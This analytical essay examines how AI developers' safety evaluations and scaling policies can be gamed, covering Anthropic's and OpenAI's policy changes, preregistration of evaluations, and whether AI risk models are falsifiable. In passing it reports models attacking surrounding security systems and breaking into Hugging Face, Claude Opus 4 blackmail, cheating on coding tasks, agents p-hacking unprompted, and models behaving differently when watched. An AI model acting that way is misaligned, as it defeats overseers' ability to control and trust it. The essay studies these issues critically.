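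Anthropic also relaxed some rules that it had just failed to meet. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and the new policy extended the interval to six months. It had not designed its evaluations in one area to show the required buffer of sixfold further scaling before a model might become dangerous, and the new policy dropped the sixfold figure. Both changes had plausible reasons, since frequent deadlines had led to rushed testing and nobody knew how to predict a sixfold buffer with confidence. But when a developer misses its own standard and then lowers it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or is excusing its own failure.

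The safeguards that a threshold triggers can change too. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons. The standard already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision extended this to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. That may well be right, but Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time that same month, and the argument would have been more convincing if it had been made before the company was about to have to meet the standard.

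Some tests have also become less useful as models have improved. By February 2026, Anthropic's models did well on most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. High scores didn't prove that the risk was high either, because knowing biology is only part of making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

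Anthropic also decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out now took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It didn't rely on those assessments alone, and published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work. Judgement is not necessarily worse than a saturated test, but outsiders can't tell how often it is wrong, and the people judging here worked for a company that wanted to find the model below the threshold.

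Anthropic has since redefined that threshold twice. Under the current version, a model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. In April 2026, Anthropic explained that "double" referred to the progress of AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it addressed what that speed should be compared with.

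Suppose AI capabilities used to multiply by 9 each year, and would now multiply by only 3 if people worked without AI. If AI tools keep the factor at 9, they have doubled the speed of progress, since two years at a factor of 3 also give 9. But progress is no faster than it used to be, so under the July wording the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic chose this wording because it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is little sign of that. The drawback is that AI could be responsible for half of all progress without triggering the threshold.

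Other changes have made the policy stricter. In 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and in April 2026 it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The May 2026 change to CB-2, the threshold in the Mythos 5.1 case, is harder to classify. Anthropic said only that the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about.

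In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, saying that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the list of dangers needing research. OpenAI still has a risk tier for harmful manipulation in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The April revision also allowed OpenAI to require weaker safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm the rival's release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

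### The end of Anthropic's unilateral pause

Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026. Until then, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the original promise as one to pause if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

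Version 3.0 removed that promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, which weakened the public case for action. Second, American politics had moved towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Third, some of the safeguards needed for more capable models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. RAND, a research institute, had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

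The new policy adds the argument that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will no longer be able to do safety research on the strongest models.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had made important decisions because they trusted promises Anthropic was now breaking. Mowshowitz also described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. The objection has force even if Anthropic is right about competition. Anthropic says it knew in 2023 that it might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone, and that it hoped governments would have stepped in by then. A promise to stop is most useful to outsiders when stopping would be expensive, and they can rely on it less if the company can withdraw it as that time approaches.

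Anthropic still commits to delaying if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. In April it added that it might pause in other cases. But Anthropic itself judges whether these conditions apply, and it expects that it will often lack the information to be sure.

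The change may also affect the tests. Under the old policy, a bad result could in principle have stopped Anthropic's work, which gave the company a strong reason to prefer tests that were easy to pass. It now has less to lose by reporting that a model has crossed a threshold, but such a report also commits it to less.

### OpenAI's "Critical" model

Developers sometimes find that their own models have crossed a safety threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so.

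Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench but might have seen the answers during training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

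These are successes, so they don't depend on the assumptions that make failures hard to interpret. OpenAI still had to judge whether these successes amounted to "many" hardened critical systems. The Critical rating brought OpenAI delays, restrictions on customers and more monitoring, so the company had good reasons to prefer a lower one, even though a Critical rating also advertises a model's power.

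Outside evidence has since supported the rating. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported a test on the hardest simulated company network that the institute, a British government body, had built. The released GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. A model had first beaten the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April, and Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the speed of progress had surprised the institute.

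Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. By the same arithmetic used for failures, this implies a true success rate of at least 78% on this network. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

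Thesis9 also notes that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards was right for a test of ability. The missing defenders and the head start made the test easier, so they weaken the evidence that Astra could break into a real company. If the model had failed even with these advantages, the failure would have been more reassuring. Irregular's results also suggest that Astra has limits. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol in all three of the firm's sets of tests, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" problems in FrontierCyber.

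OpenAI only partly followed its own plan for this situation. Its 2025 framework said the company expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. But as of 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the update was still to come. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

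The framework also required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules and let other work continue. It had separately stopped some training for two weeks after another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it held back its largest training run until 28 August. These measures slowed development considerably but did not halt it completely. The framework allows this because the required halt ends once OpenAI has specified safeguards that it judges good enough.

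OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing its rating (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). By then the question had changed from whether Astra was dangerous to whether its safeguards worked, and OpenAI had written the tests for that too. On one set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the framework, staff are supposed to set a pass line for each safeguard, but the September announcement didn't give a minimum acceptable refusal rate. Refusals were only one layer of protection, since separate systems also monitored for misuse.

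Another test checked whether a model given a very hard hacking task would attack the surrounding security systems instead, as had happened in the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. How reassuring Astra's result is depends on the number of tests, which OpenAI didn't give in the announcement. Astra's true rate could be as high as 14% if there were 20 tests, or 0.3% if there were 1,000.

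## Preregistering AI evaluations

An AI evaluator could often have seen a model's answers before preregistering a test, unlike a psychologist whose participants haven't given any yet. Once a company releases a model, anyone with an account can put the test questions to it repeatedly, adjust the wording or scoring until the result suits them, and then file a plan for the version that worked. The plan would still have a genuine date from before the official run. A developer has even more opportunity, because it can query its own model before outsiders know the model exists.

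In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers register their plan for a language model that nobody has released yet. They are mainly concerned with researchers who use a model to measure things, for example by sorting thousands of documents into categories, and who can change the answer by rewording the instructions.

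### Registering for the next model

The researcher first settles the procedure using current models, then files a plan with the exact prompts and settings, the formula for the result, the statistical test, and rules for unusable answers. The plan also specifies which future models qualify, precisely enough for a stranger to decide whether a new release qualifies. It might name certain model families and set a maximum price or a minimum score on some other test. The researcher then runs the study on the first qualifying model released after the plan is filed. Over the ten months that Thomas and colleagues examined, the median wait from a random registration date was about ten days.

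This works only if tricks that produce a false result on one model tend to fail on the next. To measure how often they fail, Thomas and colleagues chose two tasks with no real effect to find. In the first, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the AI share should have been zero. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries, each pair covering two consecutive days for one person, and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, and the second day was lower about half the time. A researcher promoting a diet would want the model to pick the second day more often than that.

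Thomas and colleagues tried 11 set-ups on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some set-ups hinted at the desired answer, while others added worked examples, made the model's output more random, or presented ten items at once. A result counted as false if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. For each false result, they checked whether the same set-up also gave one on the next model released:

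mitigation rate = false results that did not recur on the next model ÷ all false results with a next model to check

The mitigation rate estimates severity because it shows how often a false claim that had passed on one model would fail the registered test. The first two rows of the table are totals of the results that Thomas and colleagues published for each model, excluding cases where a model gave too few usable answers.

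| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Models on which at least one set-up gave a false result | 12 of 19 (63%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| False results among all combinations of model and set-up | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| False results that did not recur on the next model | 17 of 23 (73.9%) | 32 of 44 (72.7%) |

A researcher who could search all 11 set-ups on a current model would have found a false result in the diaries on 15 of 18 models, so the severity of that test is about 17%. Having to wait for the next model, as the protocol requires, raises the severity to about 73%. This increases the maximum likelihood ratio of a pass from 1.2 to 3.7, but a single test run honestly at the usual 5% level could reach 20.

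The main reason for the gap is the low pass threshold. A model choosing between the two days at random would have about a 31% chance of picking the second day at least 53 times in 100. A conventional significance test would require 59%, which only two of the 184 diary results reached. Thomas and colleagues deliberately set the threshold low to detect small shifts, but this means many of the false results were probably due to chance. In the diary task, a false result recurred 27% of the time, hardly more than the 24% rate for all set-ups. In the peer-review task, it recurred 26% of the time, compared with 12% for all set-ups, so some of those tricks seem to have carried over.

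The protocol did not hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day was lower in most pairs, the next model detected this about as often as the original model did on a retest. A researcher who deliberately registered the most promising trick would still have failed at least 60% of the time.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered their plan on 25 March 2026, and the first qualifying model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven set-ups had given a false result on the previous model, GPT 5.4, and six of them did not on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the true rate of non-recurrence could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%. OpenAI had released GPT 5.4 shortly before the registration, and it was not on the plan's list of pilot models. Thomas and colleagues say that including it has no bearing on the confirmatory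 analysis, but it does change the count. Without it, the comparison would have been with GPT 5.3, on which five set-ups gave a false result and none recurred, so the late addition made their result look slightly worse.

### Tricks that work on every model

The protocol guards against set-ups that exploit one model's quirks, but not against a test that any model would pass. Ten of the 12 false diary results that recurred came from two of the 11 set-ups. One gave the model a few worked examples before the question and produced false results on 8 of 17 models, including four releases in a row. The other differed from the plain prompt only in a setting that should hardly have mattered, so its false results may be due to chance. Picking out the two worst set-ups after seeing the results also exaggerates how much they differ from the rest. But worked examples could plausibly push many models in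 the same direction, and a researcher who found such a push could register a test that uses it and expect to pass.

The same weakness matters more in a rule-out evaluation. If a developer gives its models too few attempts or poor tools, the next model will also do badly, and the developer will conclude that the model is safe. Registering the number of attempts and the tools in advance stops the developer from cutting them back later, but doesn't ensure that they are adequate.

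A safety claim also concerns one particular model, and the developer can test early versions of it during training. Registration could still help when a developer releases a series of models. For example, before testing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could have registered how many working days of expert effort the model would have to replace to count as crossing the CB-2 threshold. That would have addressed Mowshowitz's complaint that the number was missing.

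### Guidelines for planning an evaluation

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues set out a general six-phase procedure, with three phases before any data collection. Evaluators first write down why they are doing the evaluation, what they want to measure, and what would count as success. They then choose and justify their methods and specify the analysis. In the third phase, they write a project plan and file everything in a time-stamped repository, either publicly or for selected people. After running the tests and analysing the data, they write a report that explains every departure from the plan.

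PREP-Eval partly addresses Anthropic's reason for dropping tests specified in advance, which was that its best tests changed too often. It lets a company change a test if the company discloses and explains the change. But Carro and colleagues don't cover how the results should decide whether to release a model, and in a rule-out evaluation that decision depends on the pass line. They designed the procedure mainly for small and medium-sized teams, and doubt that it can cover everything a large developer does with a frontier model. So far they have applied it only to five existing studies after the fact and one invented case, which can't show whether using it from the start changes what evaluators find.

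They also write that a time-stamped plan allows people "to be sure" that evaluators did not use questionable practices to make a model look better. That claim is too strong, because psychologists often depart from their plans without saying so. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, who ran the Beatles experiment, called preregistration "neither necessary nor sufficient for credible science" in the title of a 2021 paper. If a journal or regulator treated a registration number as a mark of quality, it would reward evaluators for filing a plan even when the test was easy to pass.

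The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, a common kind of evaluation in which a computer scores answers to a set of test questions. NIST requested comments on the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft asks evaluators to define their objectives, then choose benchmarks that fit them, and only then design and run the test. Evaluators should also qualify the claims they make from the results. The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to add repeated runs of each task as a basic requirement, because a single run can give a badly wrong estimate of what a model can do.

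*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft. Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union contributed to it. It calls preregistration best practice in its glossary but does not include filing a plan among its steps. Its main safeguard is to split the test questions. It suggests, as a starting point, that evaluators use 70% to 80% of the questions to try out prompts and settings, and keep the other 20% to 30% unseen for the final score.

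The split keeps evaluators from inflating a score by tuning their prompts to the questions they report on. It does little to prevent a score from being too low, which is the error that helps a developer pass a rule-out evaluation. A developer that stops tuning early will get a low score on the unseen questions too. The network also wants evaluators to record every setting they tried and discarded. That would help more, because readers could see how hard the evaluators worked to bring out the model's abilities.

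### What public records show

Outsiders currently get little of this information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the published record lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as a prompt or sampling setting. Where both a developer and an outside party had reported results, the developers gave 0.0% of these details and the outside parties gave 16.6%.

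For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold about half the time. A developer's safety claim may rest on a score that nobody else has tried to obtain and that nobody could reproduce exactly from the published details.

These records can't show how many evaluators preregister. The field is new, and Reuel and colleagues collected what people had published and left commitments made before a run to separate registries. Some developers may set their passing thresholds internally beforehand and never mention it, but readers can't credit them for following a plan they never hear of. Even a public plan would be of limited use for most of these results, because readers don't know which prompt the developer used and so can't check it against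 the plan.

### Hashes and trusted timestamps

A developer may have good reasons to keep a plan secret for a while. Questions about weapons could help an attacker, and published answers could end up in a model's training data. A cryptographic hash lets the developer commit to a plan without publishing it. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, always the same one for the same file. Changing one digit of the pass threshold would produce a completely different string, and with a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The developer publishes the string before the test and the file afterwards, and anyone can recompute the hash from the file to check that it matches the published string.

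The date has to come from someone other than the developer. A registry can supply it, or the developer can use OpenTimestamps, which anchors hashes in Bitcoin's public ledger. Altering an old entry in that ledger would be enormously expensive, so the anchor is good evidence that the file existed by the recorded date.

A plan's timestamp isn't evidence that the developer had not yet seen the results, and it doesn't show that there was only one plan. A developer could seal ten plans with different passing thresholds and reveal only the strictest one that its model met, and the timestamp on that plan would still be genuine. Public registries make this harder. AsPredicted, a site for registering studies, blocks plans that nearly duplicate earlier ones, and OSF makes every plan public after a set period.

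A timestamp also doesn't show whether the pass threshold is a good one. The threshold in Anthropic's DNA-screening test was lax, and preregistering it a year earlier would not have made the test harder to pass.

### Two authors who reported their own lapses

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) examines whether official corrections to EU laws, internet standards and scientific papers reach the public datasets that developers use to train language models. Gracia hashed the plan for each step and timestamped it through Bitcoin. For three of the steps, the timestamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results. The plans may still have come first, since Bitcoin adds new entries only about every ten minutes, but the only evidence for this is Gracia's own logs. Without the timestamps, readers would have had no reason to trust those three steps less than the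 others.

Gracia's list of deviations matters more for the main result, that 95.5% of the corrections Gracia could test for were missing from a legal dataset. The first version of the search rule was right in only 24 of 30 test cases. Gracia changed it after reading the cases and did not seal the new version. The new rule was right in all 30 cases of a fresh sample, which implies an accuracy of at least 90%. That makes it reasonable to accept the 95.5% figure, though it depends on a rule Gracia wrote after the first one failed. Gracia also made some predictions when part of the answer was already known, and describes the benefit of preregistration here as "traceability, not bold predictions".

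In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, Marincat (2026) trained 60 small AI systems to combine arithmetic operations. Each system calls the same language model four times in a row, and Marincat claimed that a system handles new combinations better if each call sees only its own part of the problem. In an earlier study of the same claim, the median accuracy had to be at least 0.70 to pass. It was 0.6988, and Marincat reported that as a failure. Without a fixed threshold, it would have been easy to round the result to 70% and call it a success.

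For the new study, the plan required the restricted systems to beat the unrestricted ones by at least 20 percentage points in 11 of 12 matched pairs. They did so in all 12, with a median lead of about 85 points. Marincat had also planned that nobody would see results until all 60 systems were finished, but the software scored each system as soon as it was ready. So Marincat saw results before correcting an error in the records and before reaching the final verdict.

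The correction changed the number of cases in one secondary test from 1,224 to 2,448 but did not change the scoring program or the recorded results. The smallest lead in any pair was 39 points, nearly twice what the plan required, so an early look is unlikely to have turned a failure into a pass. The same lapse would have been much more worrying in the earlier study, where the verdict depended on about a tenth of a percentage point.

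Readers can make these judgements because both authors kept dated plans and reported where they departed from them. Readers can't tell from these two papers how many other authors have similar lapses and don't report them, but the record of preregistration in psychology suggests the number could be large.

### AI agents that test their own hypotheses

Some AI systems now propose a hypothesis, design and run the test, analyse the results and write the paper with little or no human help. Thomas and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 which found that such systems frequently p-hack without being told to.

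An agent can also make far more attempts than a person. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing a false claim, 100 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one pass. An agent could run 100 analyses in an afternoon and report the best one, while a human researcher might need weeks and would probably notice what was happening.

Thomas and colleagues suggest building their protocol into these systems, so that an agent must commit to its procedure before the model for the final test exists. This would work when the result depends on a language model's answers. Waiting for a new model would not help if the agent were analysing a fixed set of medical records, because it could already have tried every analysis on them. The final test would need new records, or old ones that the agent had never been able to open.

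Software can log everything an agent tries, which gives agents an advantage over human researchers, who rarely keep a complete record of their failed analyses. If the log shows 100 attempts, a reader can require a p-value below 0.0005 instead of 0.05, which brings the chance of at least one false pass back to about 5%. The log is useful only if the agent can't edit it or run unlogged tests.

An agent's mistakes can go unnoticed when the same model checks its work. In Gracia's study, the AI model Claude read and classified the legal corrections, and separate sessions of Claude checked the work. Two readings agreed 95.8% of the time on whether an error was serious. But if Claude misunderstands a legal phrase in one session, it may well do so in the next, and the two readings will agree on the mistake. Gracia had planned for a lawyer to review the classifications, but used ChatGPT and Gemini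 instead and let them see Claude's answers first. A law student confirmed the examples that appear in the paper, but no person checked the rest.

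## What would count against a model of AI risk

Researchers can't repeatedly test the claim that AI will probably cause a catastrophe this century, as they in principle can with an evaluation result. The catastrophe would happen at most once, may be decades away, and in the worst cases would leave nobody to record it. In the meantime, people who expect a catastrophe and people who don't may predict almost the same observations.

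Suppose one risk model gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over 75 years, and a rival gives 0.1%. An observer initially thinks the two are equally likely to be right.

| Observation | Chance under the 20% model | Chance under the 0.1% model | Likelihood ratio | Observer's confidence in the 20% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe in the first five years | 98.5% | almost 100% | 0.985 | 49.6% |
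| No catastrophe by 2100 | 80% | 99.9% | 0.80 | 44.5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.1% | 200 | 99.5% |

Even 75 years without a catastrophe would barely count against the first model, which gave that outcome a probability of 80%. The only strong evidence would be the catastrophe itself. A model that put the risk at 95% would be much easier to refute, but people would still have to wait until 2100.

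A useful test therefore needs an earlier observation that is more likely under one model than the other. Suppose some warning sign had a 60% chance of appearing by 2030 under the first model and a 20% chance under the second. The observer's confidence in the first model would rise to 75% if the sign appeared and fall to 33% if it didn't. Either result would change the observer's confidence more than 75 quiet years would. But someone has to work out what the risk model implies about 2030 and write it down beforehand.

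### Whether the case for doom can be refuted

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of never saying what would count against the argument of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems strange preferences that nobody intended, and that once such systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the dispute because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work critics call dangerous. (Matthew Barnett of Mechanize is not the Peter Barnett who co-wrote *Declare and Justify*.)

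Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no testable predictions about the weaker systems that already exist. They don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour as support, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all human vices, so they fit a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives. Yudkowsky and Soares also give little weight to friendly behaviour, because companies train their models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies is trying to poison the office.

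The argument over human and alien vices doesn't settle much because both theories predict most of the list. A model trained on human writing will probably misbehave in human-looking ways whatever its drives are. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, by the LessWrong user S.K., offers a better candidate for an alien drive, the fascination with spirals that GPT-4o developed, but one odd habit is weak evidence for a theory about every future AI.

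The complaint about friendliness is stronger. If misbehaviour supports a theory, good behaviour has to count against it, at least a little. Suppose the theory gives some kind of misbehaviour a 30% chance of appearing and its rival gives it 10%. An undecided observer's confidence in the theory would rise from 50% to 75% if the misbehaviour appeared and fall to 44% if it didn't. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently treat friendliness as weaker evidence than misbehaviour, which is roughly what they do, but they can't treat it as no evidence. Without probabilities, nobody can tell how much years of mostly friendly chatbots should lower confidence in their theory.

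S.K. replies that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. A reader who responded to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum likewise argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until models are very capable, and that a logical argument can be a good reason for concern before then. This is a fair defence, just as cold water staying liquid doesn't refute the claim that water boils at 100 degrees. But that claim includes a temperature, and pessimists similarly need to name the capability in advance. Otherwise, they can dismiss every well-behaved model as too weak to count. Until AI reaches that level, the theory can't gain support from passing the test either, so the near-certainty in the book's title has to come from the argument alone.

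S.K. also thinks the best current models can probably tell when someone is testing them. Pessimists could therefore commit to the prediction that good behaviour will depend more and more on whether a model thinks people are watching. If researchers found that this dependence shrank as models became more capable, their theory should lose some credibility.

The prediction that things will go well needs failure conditions too. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing what goes wrong. They point out that models became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. OpenAI's Astra fits this pattern in the tests where it never attacked the surrounding security systems, as its predecessor had. But pessimists also expect fixes to work, or seem to work, on models that are too weak to resist them,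 so this result hardly favours either side.

The two sides differ more about what comes next. Barnett and colleagues expect a middle period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people can still notice and correct problems. Their essay doesn't say what result would prove them wrong, though it could. For example, the same fault might keep returning in new models after developers thought they had fixed it, or a model might hide a fault from people looking for it. They could reasonably answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever predicts something unprecedented, but that only determines who has to argue first.

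### Twenty-two people look for a test

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, to look for predictions on which they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The concerned group were all experts in the field, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism community.

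| Median | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
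| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two sides agreed that powerful AI was coming and gave fairly similar estimates of the chance that it would eventually do great harm, but they disagreed about how soon. After eight weeks, they could summarise each other's arguments well but had barely converged. The concerned group's median fell by five percentage points, though many participants attributed their changes to something other than the project's arguments.

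Participants proposed questions, most of which would have an answer by 2030, and the researchers estimated how far each answer would shift each group's forecast for 2100. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously. The concerned group would worry less if years of further progress passed without one. Even so, the researchers expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points, or 5%, of the 22.7-point gap between the groups' forecasts.

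Two groups can disagree widely even when the answer to a single question would remove much of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest this is unlikely, because if such a question existed, the groups would already disagree less. But suppose the concerned side thinks a warning sign is 90% likely by 2030, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 22% if it appears and 2% if it doesn't. The sceptics think the sign is only 1% likely, and put the risk at 10% with it and 0.02% without it. Their overall forecasts are then 20% and 0.12%, as in the study. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to two if the sign doesn't appear, and to 12 if it does. The participants looked hard for a question like this and didn't find one. Most of their disagreement seems to have been about what happens after 2030, or about what the same events would mean.

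The disagreement also went beyond AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived. No evaluation of a language model will settle which starting point is better.

The two sides are unlikely to agree on a single decisive test of AI risk. A set of tests is more realistic, because different evidence would persuade each side. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about research on aligning AI with human intentions, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power. The two sides would also have to agree on how thoroughly evaluators must search, since a cursory search that found nothing would give the concerned group no reason to worry less. Both sides should record how much they would change their estimates after each result,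 since people who know they can shift by only one point in 20 may otherwise not bother to shift at all.

One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. It is sensible to consider this, but if everyone waits for their peers to change first, a group can hold its position long after its members have privately begun to doubt it.

### Forecasters who grade themselves

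The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has done more than most to make its account of AI risk checkable. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In one branch, AI pretends to share people's goals until it is ready to confront them. The scenario included numerical predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They raised the figure to about 75% in July, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

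The AI Futures Project had published its predictions beforehand, but it still had to choose how to grade them. Averaging all 15 predictions individually would have given 75%, and taking their median 84%. The project instead averaged by category, because nearly half the predictions were about computing power and it considered those less informative. This gave a worse grade. For one prediction, the result also depended on what progress was compared with. The prediction was about the length of coding task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as on a typical path from the project's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph it had originally shared, which contained an error.

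The scenario also predicted that ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023. A footnote excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompted. Grok's "MechaHitler" episode was partly prompted and partly spontaneous, and the graders left open whether it was a counterexample.

Some misses are weak evidence against the scenario in particular, because other forecasters made similar ones. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and the best model got 74.5%. But respondents to a separate survey also overestimated progress, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81%. The project analysed that survey with two other organisations in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

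Outsiders have graded the scenario more harshly. Second Thoughts, a blog, pointed out that by the project's own estimate, uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, was only 17% of what the project had predicted. One of the forecasters explained in a comment on the AI Futures Project (2026) blog that they had overestimated uplift at the start of 2025, before METR published a trial showing that AI tools slowed programmers down. That arguably made the grade too low, since AI had improved from a lower starting point than they had assumed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with data from inside OpenAI and Google and found that its task lengths were more than 100 times too long. But those data cover messy everyday work, while the scenario's figures refer to METR's tests, so the same forecast can be far too early by Naam's measure and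 on schedule by METR's.

For the end of 2026, the scenario predicted that AI would make AI research 1.9 times as fast, and that the leading company would have $55 billion in annual revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. The milestones are clear, but the project never said what would follow if none were met. Its method is to write a detailed scenario, wait, check whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely", and then adjust the scenario's speed. The method includes no rule for deciding that events have veered off.

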